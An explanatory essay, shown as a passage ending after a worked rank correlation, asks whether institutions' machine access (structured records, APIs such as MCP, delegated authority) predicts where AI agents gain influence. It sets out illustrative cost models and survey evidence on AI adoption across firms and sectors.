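# Does Digitization Predict Where AI Agents Gain Influence?

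## What does it mean for an institution to be open to machines, and for an AI agent to have influence in it?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over several steps and can use tools to read and change things outside itself. Most current agents run on a large language model, which also powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. With the right tools, an agent can pay a bill rather than only explain how to pay it. Researchers define agents slightly differently. Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counted any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treated agency as a matter of degree but excluded any system that cannot interact with and influence an environment.

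Most agents work through systems that people built for other purposes, such as accounting packages, court filing portals and booking databases. Some institutions run almost entirely on such systems, while others still do much of their work on paper, by telephone or by hand. One hypothesis is that agents will gain real influence soonest in the sectors whose work is already open to software. Stated loosely, this is close to obvious. Whether a testable version is true depends on what "open" and "influence" mean.

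### One invoice in four forms

Suppose a cleaning company bills a public hospital 1,840 euros for a month's work. If the bill comes on paper, a clerk opens the envelope, reads the amount and types it into the accounting software. The European Commission notes in its guidance on electronic invoicing that a paper invoice contains data, displays the data for people to read, and is a physical object. It adds that these three characteristics are so closely joined that people rarely notice they can be separated.

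Scanning the invoice lets the hospital email and archive it, but the file contains only an image of the figures. According to E-Rechnung Bund, the German federal government's e-invoicing site, someone must still enter the figures by hand or run text recognition software. A PDF that never existed on paper has the same problem.

In its third form the invoice is structured data, usually in XML, a text format in which labels mark what each item is. The amount due sits in a field labelled as the amount due, so the hospital's software can import it without anyone looking at it. *Directive 2014/55/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) counts only this third form as an electronic invoice, because the recipient must be able to process it automatically, and excludes "a mere image file". The directive also divides compatibility between two organizations' systems into meaning, format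 and method of transmission. Two systems can exchange a file successfully but disagree on its meaning, for example if only one takes "amount" to include tax. EU legislators thought such ambiguity common enough to need a shared standard.

In the fourth form, software can approve the invoice and pay it. The file may be the same as before, but the hospital's purchasing system now holds the original order, so software can compare the invoice with it. The hospital's bank also accepts payment instructions from the hospital's software. This is why the EU wanted its standard to be compatible with payment standards, though it left the payer free to check the amount and the recipient first.

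The scanned invoice is *digitized*, meaning a computer can store, copy and display it. The XML invoice is also *machine-readable*, because software can identify each item and its meaning without a person's help. An invoice that software can approve and pay is *machine-operable*. People often use "digitized" for all three, but an organization can spend heavily on scanning and still have only the first. The difference between digitized and machine-readable has also become less clear since 2014, because current language models can read a picture of an invoice, at some cost and with some errors. To pay the invoice, software still needs a login and a bank that accepts the instruction.

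### Tools, APIs and MCP

To pay the cleaning bill, an agent needs a way to send requests to the hospital's accounting program. An application programming interface, or API, is a defined way for one program to send requests to another. It specifies which requests the program accepts, what information each must contain, and what the program returns. A tool is a function that the agent can call, and many tools use an API. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools by their direct effect. Perception tools fetch and read data, such as the invoice. Reasoning tools analyse data, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by paying the invoice.

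Until recently, a developer who wanted to link a model to ten business systems had to write ten connectors. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard to replace such custom connectors. The owner of a system runs a small program, called an MCP server, that offers the system's functions as tools in a common format. In simplified form, the exchange under the MCP specification begins when the application that hosts the model requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name and expected inputs, usually with a plain-language description. The model chooses a tool and fills in the inputs, and the application sends the call to the server. The server carries out the call and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. If the model has written a payment date in the wrong format, the server can return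 an error that explains the problem, and the model can try again.

MCP has spread fast. In July 2026, its maintainers put downloads of its main development kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But MCP standardizes only the connection between an agent and a system. If the hospital keeps its purchase orders in a filing cabinet, an MCP server can't give an agent access to them.

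### Workflows, records and levers of action

*Machine access* is how far software can follow a sector's workflows, read its records and operate its levers of action. A workflow is the sequence of steps and hand-offs an institution follows to get a piece of work done. For the cleaning bill, the steps might be receiving the bill, matching it against the order, getting a budget holder's approval and making the payment. A record is stored information the institution relies on, here the invoice, the order and the supplier's bank details. A lever of action is a step that changes something in the world, here the approval and the transfer of money.

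An institution can open one of these layers to machines without opening the others. A hospital with perfect XML invoices may still require an ink signature before any payment, so an agent could read the records but not pay on its own. Another hospital may let its software send payments, but only a longtime finance manager knows the rule for who approves what. An agent there could send money but couldn't tell whether it was supposed to. Of the three layers, the workflow is probably the easiest to overlook, because staff who know the routine have never needed to write it down.

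An agent with complete access may still need a person's approval to act. *Delegated authority* is permission to act without a person approving each step. The hospital might let an agent pay any bill under 500 euros that matches an order and have it send the rest, including the cleaning bill, to a clerk. Stein draws the same distinction, arguing that an agent's tools determine which actions it can take, while its autonomy depends on how people configure it. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks its user to approve every action by default, but the user can turn this off without adding any tools.

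The MCP specification allows both arrangements. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it lets a tool pause partway through a call until the user confirms. Developers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, so that the application can ask for approval when needed. An unlabelled tool counts as potentially destructive. Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses that these labels are only hints, since a server can falsely label a tool as read-only and use it to delete files. An institution that wants a firm limit on what its agents do has to build that limit into its own permissions.

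### What counts as influence

*Agent influence* is the share of consequential actions in a sector that agents take or in effect decide, weighted by what is at stake. As a formula:

influence = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here i runs over all the consequential actions in the sector during some period, and wᵢ is the stake in action i. The value of dᵢ is 1 if an agent took or in effect decided the action, 0 if a person or conventional software did, and between 0 and 1 if the decision was shared.

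An agent's measured share of influence depends heavily on how its actions are weighted. For example, a hypothetical wholesaler pays 990 supplier bills averaging 500 euros in one month and sets credit limits averaging 200,000 euros for ten customers. If an agent sets the limits and people pay the bills, the agent accounts for 1 percent of the actions. Weighted by money, it accounts for 2,000,000 of 2,495,000 euros, or about 80 percent. Money is a crude weight because a customer may never use the credit, and it doesn't work at all for a court filing or a medical referral. Stein instead uses a rating from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, which scores occupations from 0 to 100 by the impact of their decisions. This rating can be applied to any kind of work, but it gives every action in an occupation the same weight, so an accountant's calendar entry counts as much as a payment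 the accountant makes.

Discussions of AI often use three other measures in place of influence. *Model capability* is what a model can do in tests. *Exposure* is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. *Adoption* is the share of firms or workers that report using AI for any purpose. The table compares the wholesaler with a rival of the same size and trade, where every employee drafts emails with a chatbot that has no tools.

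| Measure | Rival: all 400 staff use a chatbot | Wholesaler: one agent sets credit limits, no other AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Same | Same |
| Exposure | Same | Same |
| Adoption, by workers | 100 percent | Close to zero |
| Adoption, by firms | Counts as an adopter | Counts as an adopter |
| Agent influence | None | Large |

These two firms would look the same in a survey of firms and appear in the wrong order in a survey of workers. User surveys also often fail to separate the use of language models from the use of agents, as Stein notes. Capability can be a misleading measure of influence too. Anthropic found signs of what it calls a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

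The hardest words in the definition are "in effect decide". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that can only recommend trades with one that executes them. The difference is real, but a recommendation that nobody ever rejects is hard to tell from a decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything an agent proposes keeps formal authority but has lost most of the real authority.

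The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a dispute of this kind in *Case C-634/21* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that computes credit scores. When she asked how SCHUFA had arrived at her score, it withheld the details as a trade secret and said it only supplied information to clients, who made the decisions. The German court that referred the case disagreed, saying that the score normally determines whether and how a lender will contract with someone. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that the law covers refusals of credit, which left the question of whether a score counts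 as a decision. The court ruled that it does, in so far as clients such as banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit (CJEU press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

SCHUFA's score comes from a statistical method and involves no agent, but the same reasoning applies to agents. What matters is the part the output plays in the outcome, regardless of who signs off on the decision. This test will be hard to apply to agents. If people rarely override an agent, they could be deferring to it, or they could be checking its output and agreeing. The share of the agent's mistakes that they catch would be better evidence.

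### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that, among sectors where models are equally capable of the work, agents will take a larger share of consequential actions, and do so sooner, in sectors that had more machine access beforehand. The usual explanation is that connecting an agent costs less where the interfaces already exist.

The words "equally capable" are needed because access and capability tend to occur together. Programmers work almost entirely on computers, and models are very good at programming, so either could explain the early use of agents in software. The word "beforehand" is needed to avoid circular reasoning. Institutions that want agents will build interfaces for them, so a count of MCP servers in a sector would partly measure the influence it was supposed to predict.

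The best test cases are those in which access grows for reasons unrelated to agents, and European invoicing may become one. The European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025) makes structured invoices the default for value added tax (VAT), largely to fight fraud and narrow a gap in VAT revenue estimated at 93 billion euros in 2020. By July 2030, every EU business must use a standard electronic format for sales to governments and to businesses in other member states, according to the Irish tax authority's guide *ViDA and VAT modernisation*. This will open many records to machines at once, but it will do much less to let agents act, since no tax rule obliges a firm to let software approve its payments.

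Testing whether agents gain influence "sooner" requires a threshold fixed in advance, such as the date on which they pass a tenth of a sector's weighted actions. The hypothesis concerns when agents gain influence and how much, because they can gain some without machine access. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, writes that when a model has no tools, it lists the steps and "you become its hands". In any sector, an agent that can read records but not act on them can likewise work through people. The hypothesis implies only that this route is slower and gives agents less influence.

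Several findings would count against the claim that digitization predicts where AI agents gain influence. The clearest would be two sectors where agents are equally capable, but the less accessible one passed the threshold first or both passed it together. That could happen if agents became so good at using screens and documents made for people that prior access stopped mattering. Another would be a sector where agents could read the records and operate the systems, but institutions withheld delegated authority for years, while authority elsewhere followed some other factor, such as who bears the losses from mistakes. A third would be institutions deciding to use agents before building the access.

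Digitization could also fail to predict agent influence because conventional software can already take many of the consequential actions in a highly digitized sector, and may do so cheaply and predictably. Those actions still count in the formula's denominator, and agents would have to displace software that works in order to take them over. If this effect is strong, agents could have less influence in the most accessible sectors than in moderately accessible ones, where the records are readable but people still make the decisions.

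## Why would machine access decide where agents gain influence?

Before an agent can do much in an organization, someone has to connect it to the organization's systems, put the records into a usable form and work out who approves what. The *connection cost* is the one-off cost of this work. An organization with good machine access has already paid most of it, usually for reasons unrelated to agents.

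In a simple cost model, an agent takes over a type of action when

N(w − c − m − pL) > F

N is the number of actions over the planning period, and each action costs w when a human does it and c when an agent does it. Checking costs m per action, the agent's error rate is p, each error causes a loss of L, and F is the connection cost. (This w is an amount of money, unlike the stakes wᵢ in the formula for influence.) The term in brackets is the saving per action, and the total saving has to exceed the connection cost.

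### A worked example

Suppose a hospital chain pays 100,000 supplier bills a year and plans one year ahead. All the figures are illustrative. A clerk costs $4 per bill, while an AI agent costs $0.20 plus $0.50 to check its work. The agent gets 1 percent of bills wrong and each mistake costs $100, so errors add an average of $1 per bill. The agent therefore saves $2.30 per bill, or $230,000 over the year.

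| Illustrative case | Saving before connection cost | After a $50,000 API connection | After a $600,000 rebuild of paper files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 bills, $100 per error | $230,000 | $180,000 | −$370,000 |
| 300,000 bills, $100 per error | $690,000 | $640,000 | $90,000 |
| 100,000 bills, $500 per error | −$170,000 | −$220,000 | −$770,000 |

With $100 errors, the API connection pays for itself in about eleven weeks, while the rebuild takes more than two and a half years. A high connection cost may therefore only delay the agent, so the hypothesis is about where agents gain influence sooner. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory et al., 2025) makes the same point about fixed costs in general: a firm usually chooses between adopting a technology now and adopting it later.

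If each error costs $500, the agent loses an average of $1.70 per bill. The chain would lose money even if the connection were free, and processing more bills would increase the loss. Machine access lowers F, but that doesn't make an action worthwhile when its errors cost too much.

The example assumes that clerks never make mistakes. If they do, only the agent's extra errors count against it. At $500 per error, an agent that gets 1 percent of bills wrong would still save money, before the connection cost, if clerks got more than 0.34 percent wrong. Where conventional software already pays the bills, each one costs perhaps a few cents to process, so an agent at 20 cents saves nothing.

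Costly errors are a particular problem for the hypothesis because influence is weighted by what is at stake, and the cost of an error, L, usually rises with the stakes. A cheap connection may therefore help least with the actions that count most. Important decisions also take up more expensive human time, so w rises too. The outcome depends on whether the agent can keep its error rate below (w − c − m)/L, which is 3.3 percent with $100 errors and 0.66 percent with $500 errors.

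Reducing errors can be expensive. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) estimated how accuracy improves with more training data and larger models in computer vision, the automated analysis of images. They concluded that going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so firms often do best to automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. A firm that rents a general-purpose language model is better off because it benefits when the developer improves the model.

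### How much does the connection cost matter?

Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a similar rule in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*: a producer gives a task to AI when computing, review and correction together cost no more than human work. They note that the savings would also have to cover any fixed investment in integration. But their main model sets F to zero by assuming that the infrastructure for established workflows already exists. It also assumes that AI and people deliver the same accepted output, so no costly error gets past review. Because of these assumptions, the model can't show how much access matters.

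The best estimates of fixed costs come from computer vision. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines which vision tasks are cost-effective to automate, since exposure alone can't predict how fast automation will spread. An article from Brookings, a US think tank, reports that automation is technically feasible for 80 percent of vision tasks. Once the cost of customizing systems for each business is included, only 23 percent of tasks, measured by pay, are both feasible and cost-effective. Li and colleagues put the cost-effective share at about 11 percent of the pay for vision-exposed work when each firm deploys its own system. The share rises sharply when many firms use one service and split its development cost.

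The volume of similar actions in a sector can matter more than machine access. *AI and Scale* (Lashkari, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 63 percent of the variation in AI's comparative advantage across vision tasks to scale. By the same logic, a sector with poor access but an enormous number of similar actions could get agents before a small, well-digitized one.

These percentages don't carry over directly to language-model agents, because the fixed costs in the vision research include training or adapting a model, and firms that rent a general-purpose model avoid much of that. They still have to connect the model to their records. A vendor can sell one connector for a popular accounting package to thousands of clients, while each hospital has to organize its own paper files. Widely used standard software should therefore lower the connection cost more than an equally digital system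 that only one firm uses.

Evidence on the cost of connecting agents is thinner. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* surveyed more than 500 technical leaders in late 2025, and 46 percent named integration as a challenge, 42 percent data quality and 39 percent managing change. Anthropic sells agents, and the survey recorded opinions about obstacles, which may be a poor guide to what they cost. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at companies that use its model Claude, and reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. The cost of that reorganization is also part of F, and an API does little to reduce it.

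The agent's running cost seems to matter less. In the example, doubling c to $0.40 reduces the $230,000 saving by only $20,000. In a preliminary analysis of business use of Claude, Appel and colleagues also found that a 1 percent higher cost was associated with only 0.29 percent less use among otherwise similar tasks.

### The scarcest layer

An agent needs all three layers of machine access to complete an action alone, so the layer available for the fewest actions limits the share it can complete. Suppose software can follow the workflow for 90 percent of the actions in one sector and read the records for 90 percent, but can operate the levers for only 10 percent. In another sector, all three figures are 60 percent. The averages are close, at 63 and 60 percent, but an agent can complete at most 10 percent of actions alone in the first sector and at most 60 percent in the second. The true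 shares can be much lower if different layers are missing for different actions.

Economists call a process in which one weak part can spoil the whole an O-ring process, after the failed seal that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Appel and colleagues suggest that such processes may help explain why AI use is so concentrated. In their data on business use, the least-used 80 percent of task categories made up only 10.5 percent of usage. A task might need reasoning that the model can't do, data that the firm can't access, or a regulatory approval that doesn't exist, and any one of these could block adoption. They did not test this explanation.

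The position of a gap also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of necessary steps. If AI carries out several neighbouring steps, a person needs to check only the final result. A human step in the middle adds another check. At the hospital chain, an agent might read a bill, match it with the order and prepare the payment, with one check at the end. If the orders are on paper, a clerk has to step in halfway, and the chain may pay for checking twice.

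Demirer and colleagues compared this model with data on business processes and occupations. Among workflows with the same share of steps exposed to AI, AI carried out a smaller share of steps in those where the exposed steps were more scattered. This is a correlation, and it concerns what AI could do more than which systems it could reach. But a closed system in the middle of a workflow should interrupt an agent in much the same way as a step it can't do.

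A strict minimum is too strong, though, because people can fill the gaps. A clerk could type the agent's decisions into a closed payment system. If that takes $2.50 worth of time per bill, it costs more than the $2.30 saved. But if the agent is drafting a contract that would otherwise take $400 of a lawyer's time, $2.50 of typing hardly matters. The scarcest layer should therefore limit agents most in frequent actions that each save little money. Agents that can use screens made for people may also get around some gaps.

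Anthropic (2026), in the January edition of its Economic Index, estimated how much such bottlenecks could matter for productivity. In its baseline, AI adds 1.8 percentage points to annual US labour productivity growth over a decade. The gain fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points when it assumed that the tasks within a job depend more heavily on one another, so that the tasks AI speeds up least hold back the rest. The size of the drop depends on how easily one task is assumed to substitute for another. A strict minimum is the extreme case in which substitution is impossible.

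### Checking and undoing

Digitization can also lower m and L. Most digital systems can log who did what and when. With such a log, software can compare every payment with the order and the delivery record, then send only the mismatches to a clerk. A clerk working from paper would have to pull out every file.

Checking agents' work matters more as agents get cheaper and produce more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff began building tools to monitor the agents. Anthropic is not a typical employer because it develops AI, but other firms that run many agents could face the same problem.

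Errors do less damage when people can reverse an agent's actions. In the example with $500 billing errors, the bank might hold each payment for a day, giving the hospital chain time to catch half of the errors and cancel them at a cost of $10 each. The average loss per error would fall from $500 to $255, and the agent would save $0.75 per bill. The total savings of $75,000 would cover the API connection. Without the hold, the agent lost money on every bill, so even a free connection would not have made it worth using. Programmers have long been able to undo errors because version control software lets them restore earlier code, which is another reason, besides model capability, to expect agents in software development first.

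Digital systems can also make errors worse. An agent with direct access to a payment system may repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and instant transfers are hard to recall. A slow paper process gives people time to catch a mistake. The term pL measures only the average loss, so it understates the danger to an organization that could not survive one day of very large losses.

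### Does missing context hold businesses back?

A study by Appel and colleagues bears directly on records. It covered a million exchanges from August 2025, each with one input and one response, in which businesses and developers used Claude through Anthropic's API. Anthropic's software matched the exchanges to tasks in O\*NET, and the researchers calculated the average input and output length for each of about 2,000 tasks. They treated input length as a measure of how much context a task needs, and output length as a rough measure of its complexity.

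Across tasks, each 1 percent increase in input length went with a 0.38 percent increase in output length, so outputs twice as long went with inputs roughly six times as long. Customers pay for the text they send, which gives them a reason to include only what the task requires. Appel and colleagues therefore concluded that access to information might constrain complex uses more than the models' abilities do. A programmer can often give Claude a whole codebase from one repository, but some of the information needed for a sales strategy may be known only to the account managers.

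This evidence is suggestive, but it falls well short of showing that better records cause more sophisticated use. The researchers compared different tasks and did not give any firm more context to see what changed. Harder tasks may simply have longer inputs and outputs. Output length is also a weak measure of complexity, since a one-word decision on a loan can depend on a thick file. Some exchanges came from the middle of longer sessions, where the input may have included earlier responses. Differences in input length accounted for only 29 percent of the variation in output length. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that the diminishing returns could partly reflect models performing worse on long inputs. Most importantly, the data would not include a business that gave up because its records were a mess.

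The three 2026 editions of the Economic Index do not repeat the test, but the January edition notes that users choose tasks partly by how much it costs to set up the problem for Claude, which fits the cost model. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that sales outreach and automated trading had each at least doubled their share of API use in three months. Both uses rely heavily on data that is already digital, but their growth reveals little about firms with poor records.

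The June edition comes closest to the original question. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about tasks from better-paid occupations used more text in total, but this count included both the context users supplied and what Claude wrote. In the same edition's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, respondents most often said AI would never be able to do work that requires judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation. People with at least 15 years of experience thought AI could do less of their work than newcomers thought it could do of theirs. Experienced workers may well know things that no system records, though they may also overrate how hard they are to replace.

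The 2025 result is also dated because agents increasingly look up information themselves, so customers have less need to assemble it in advance. That could weaken the bottleneck where records are digital but scattered, though not where records are on paper or nobody has written the knowledge down.

### Three predictions

If connection costs limit the use of agents, firms and sectors that are more digitized should adopt AI sooner than others of similar size doing similar work. This is a weak test on its own because adoption includes chatbots, which need hardly any connection to company systems. Digitized firms should have a larger lead in agents that use those systems than in chatbots. An equal lead in both would suggest that it comes from having more money, or more staff who like new technology.

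The mechanism also predicts how organizations use agents. Where software can read records but can't operate the controls, agents should mostly advise. Where it can do both, agents should carry out a larger share of actions themselves. Comparisons need to involve actions where errors would do similar damage, because an organization may keep an agent in an advisory role to avoid serious mistakes. Who bears the loss may also matter, which makes liability one of the rival explanations. Low-stakes, reversible actions would provide the best test. If agents only advise on these even where software can operate the controls, something other than access is limiting their role.

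When access increases suddenly, as it may under the EU's invoicing rules, agents should take over more of the affected actions, while their share of comparable actions elsewhere should change little. If their share was already rising before access increased, demand for agents may have come first. The size of the effect should depend on which layer was scarce. Opening the records while the levers stay closed should lead to more advice but little more action, whereas opening the last closed layer could produce a sudden jump.

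## Do more digitized firms and sectors adopt AI sooner?

More digitized firms are more likely to use AI, and the same is mostly true of sectors. The cost model predicts this pattern, but it would also appear if some firms simply spent more on all kinds of technology. The surveys also measure only part of machine access, because most record whether a firm keeps its information on a computer but hardly any record whether software can act on that information.

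### How statisticians measure digitization

The best early source for the United States is the 2018 Annual Business Survey, which collected data on 2017, well before firms began preparing for language-model agents. Firms reported how much of their information was digital in six areas: personnel, finance, customer feedback, marketing, supply chain and production (Zolas, Kroff and colleagues, 2020, *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*). They could answer none, up to 50 percent, more than 50 percent or all, or say that they did not collect such information. A second question covered cloud services (computing that a firm rents over the internet).

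Zolas and colleagues estimated that 90.2 percent of firms that collected any of these kinds of information were digitized, meaning that they held at least some of it digitally. A scanned invoice is enough, and a builder who keeps only the payroll on a laptop counts the same as a bank. Digital records were most common for the paperwork that every business has. Among firms that collected each kind of information, 84 percent held at least some financial information digitally, but only 46 percent did so for production and 45 percent for the supply chain.

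The OECD's 2018 classification of digital-intensive sectors compares whole sectors by their investment in computers and software, purchases of IT goods and services, robots, IT specialists and online sales. Finance ranks high, while construction and transport rank low. Because the classification relies heavily on spending and staff, it can't distinguish a sector with open, connected systems from one that spent the same amount on systems that don't exchange data.

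Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, scores firms on a Digital Intensity Index of twelve yes-or-no items, such as having fast internet, employing IT specialists and making some sales online. A firm gets a point for each yes, and four points count as a basic level. Some items change from year to year, and when Eurostat's survey covers AI, using any AI technology is one of the twelve. In those years, a firm with three points can reach the basic level just by adopting AI. Anyone who correlates the index with AI use is then partly correlating AI use with itself, unless they remove the AI item first. The US survey avoids this problem because its question about AI is separate.

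The biggest omission from the three measures is the levers of action, meaning whether software can approve a payment, file a document with a court or start a machine. Online sales come closest to covering this, since a customer's order can change the seller's books without a clerk. Otherwise, a hospital whose software pays its bills gets the same score as one that prints every invoice for signature. The measures also omit workflows, so if digitization predicts AI use in these data, the prediction is based mostly on records.

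### Do firms that use AI already have digital systems?

Zolas and colleagues found that firms that used advanced technologies, such as machine learning or robots, almost always bought cloud services, and that the great majority of firms that bought cloud services also had digital records. They call this pattern a hierarchy of technologies.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. When 90 percent of firms are digitized, almost any group of firms will be mostly digitized. In addition, between 17 and 23 percent of responses were missing. Zolas and colleagues estimated those firms' use of advanced technologies partly from their answers about digital records and the cloud, so for those firms the hierarchy is partly a result of the method. The direct correlations were small. Machine learning correlated most strongly with data analysis in the cloud, at 0.15, and digital production records, at 0.13.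 However, only 2.9 percent of firms used machine learning, so its use couldn't correlate strongly with a common practice.

*AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a better test with the same survey. Its sample is the 447,000 firms that gave usable answers about AI, of which 5.8 percent (after weighting) used it. Holding size, age, state and detailed industry constant, firms with at least one kind of digital record were 2 percentage points more likely to use AI, and firms that bought cloud services were 5 points more likely. These differences are large relative to the average of 5.8 percent.

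The connection-cost argument may partly explain the cloud's bigger lead, since cloud software usually comes with an API, while a digital record may be a scan in a folder. But the AI of 2017 also needed a lot of computing power, and renting it was often the cheapest way to get it. The result may reflect the machine learning of that period more than the work of connecting an agent today.

The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) uses official firm surveys from 15 OECD countries, covering 2017 to 2023. National confidentiality rules make it hard to pool such data, so the OECD sent the same statistical code to researchers with access in each country. In all nine countries with suitable data, firms with more "technological capital", meaning other digital technologies and digital infrastructure, were more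 likely to use AI. Staff IT skills were linked to AI use in five of six countries, but training in IT skills was linked to it in only two of five.

The supporting technologies in this study are a closer proxy for machine access than the US measure of digital records. Besides the cloud and fast broadband, they include enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which typically handles orders, stock and accounts in one system. An agent connected to an ERP system may be able to act through it as well as read its records. Still, counting a firm's other technologies can't distinguish firms that find AI easy to connect from firms that like buying technology. Generative AI had also barely begun to spread when the surveys ended.

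*Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from Denmark, linking surveys of 2,326 firms in 2023 and 1,907 in 2024 to government registers of firms and their workers. It distinguishes core AI, such as machine learning and machine vision, from generative AI, which roughly half the firms used by 2024. Larger firms and firms with better digital infrastructure were more likely to use both. Core AI was also more common where more staff had university degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and generative AI where more staff had university degrees in other subjects.

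Connection costs comfortably explain only the machine learning half of this result. A firm has to organize its data before it builds a machine learning system, so digital infrastructure should help. Generative AI needs hardly any connection, so its link with digital infrastructure probably reflects something else, such as managers who are keen on technology. But Pulito and colleagues also found that among firms already using AI, digitally mature ones used a wider range of technologies, while workforce education mattered mainly for whether a firm adopted AI at all. The wider range is closer to what the cost model predicts, since broad use tends to require connections.

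They also tested common measures of exposure against actual use, and found that measures based on AI systems' benchmark performance predicted adoption better than those based on patents or focused on large language models. So capability also predicts adoption, and digitization needs to improve on predictions based on capability alone.

None of these studies establishes whether digitization comes before AI adoption. The US survey measured both at the same time, and a firm may have bought cloud services in order to run AI. Pulito and colleagues measured workforce characteristics in 2022, before the adoption they studied, but took their digital index from the same surveys as AI use. A comparison of sectors can measure digitization first, using 2017 figures and AI use about eight years later, but there are far fewer sectors than firms.

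### Which sectors use AI now?

The main US source for recent AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes out every two weeks. The Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to about 10 percent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began to ask about AI use in any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18 percent, mostly because the question had changed.

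The change in wording affected sectors unevenly. In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that measured AI use rose by 10.6 percentage points in professional services, a 47 percent increase, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, a 159 percent increase. These figures imply that about 5 percent of manufacturers counted as AI users under the old wording and 12 percent under the new one. Most manufacturers now counted as AI users therefore seem to use it outside production.

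The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8 percent of all businesses used AI in early May 2026. The rate was 39.7 percent in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and around 14 percent in retail. The consultancy Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows the overall rate rising from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Over the same period, it shows AI use rising faster in health care and social assistance, a sector in the middle of the digitization rankings, from 18.1 to 27.6 percent.

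European sectors fall in a similar order, with wider gaps. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, more than 60 percent of information and communication firms used AI, compared with under 12 percent in construction and transport. Overall use rose from 8 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025. Among utilities, 34 percent used AI even though their main business is physical. Power and water companies already monitor and control much of their equipment by computer, which fits the hypothesis. But they also tend to be large, and large firms adopt more AI everywhere.

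Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as adoption. Allen compares three estimates for late 2025. The Census figure was 18 percent of firms, while one survey found that 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, and another found that firms using AI employed 78 percent of the workforce. All three can be right, since most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, but its data come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are unlikely to be typical. The ranking of sectors seems to vary less between sources than the level of adoption does. Finance and professional services also led in the survey of workers, at 63 and 62 percent.

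### A rank correlation for eight sectors

Since levels are so sensitive to the wording, it is safer to compare ranks. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When no sectors tie, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of sectors and d is the difference between a sector's two ranks. With the single tie here, the exact method gives the same answer to two decimal places.

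The early measure of digitization is the share of firms with digital information in 2017, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Digitalization and cloud computing, by industry*. Where the Center splits a sector into parts, as with manufacturing, the table below uses the simple average of those parts. The AI figures come from Census surveys between November 2025 and May 2026. Construction and transportation share the last two places because the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* lists both among the sectors that lag nationally.

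| Sector | Digital information, 2017 | Rank | AI use, 2025–26 | Rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 83.5% | 1 | 39.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Professional services | 80.6% | 2 | about 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Manufacturing | 77.7% | 3 | about 12% | 6 | −3 | 9 |
| Finance and insurance | 75.2% | 4 | about 30% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Health care | 72.6% | 5 | about 18% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Construction | 66.9% | 6 | among the lowest | 7.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
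| Transportation | 65.7% | 7 | among the lowest | 7.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Retail | 64.2% | 8 | about 14% | 5 | 3 | 9 |

*Own calculation from the published figures.*

The squared differences add up to 22.5. With eight sectors, n(n² − 1) is 8 × 63 = 504, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 22.5) / 504 = 1 − 0.27 = 0.73

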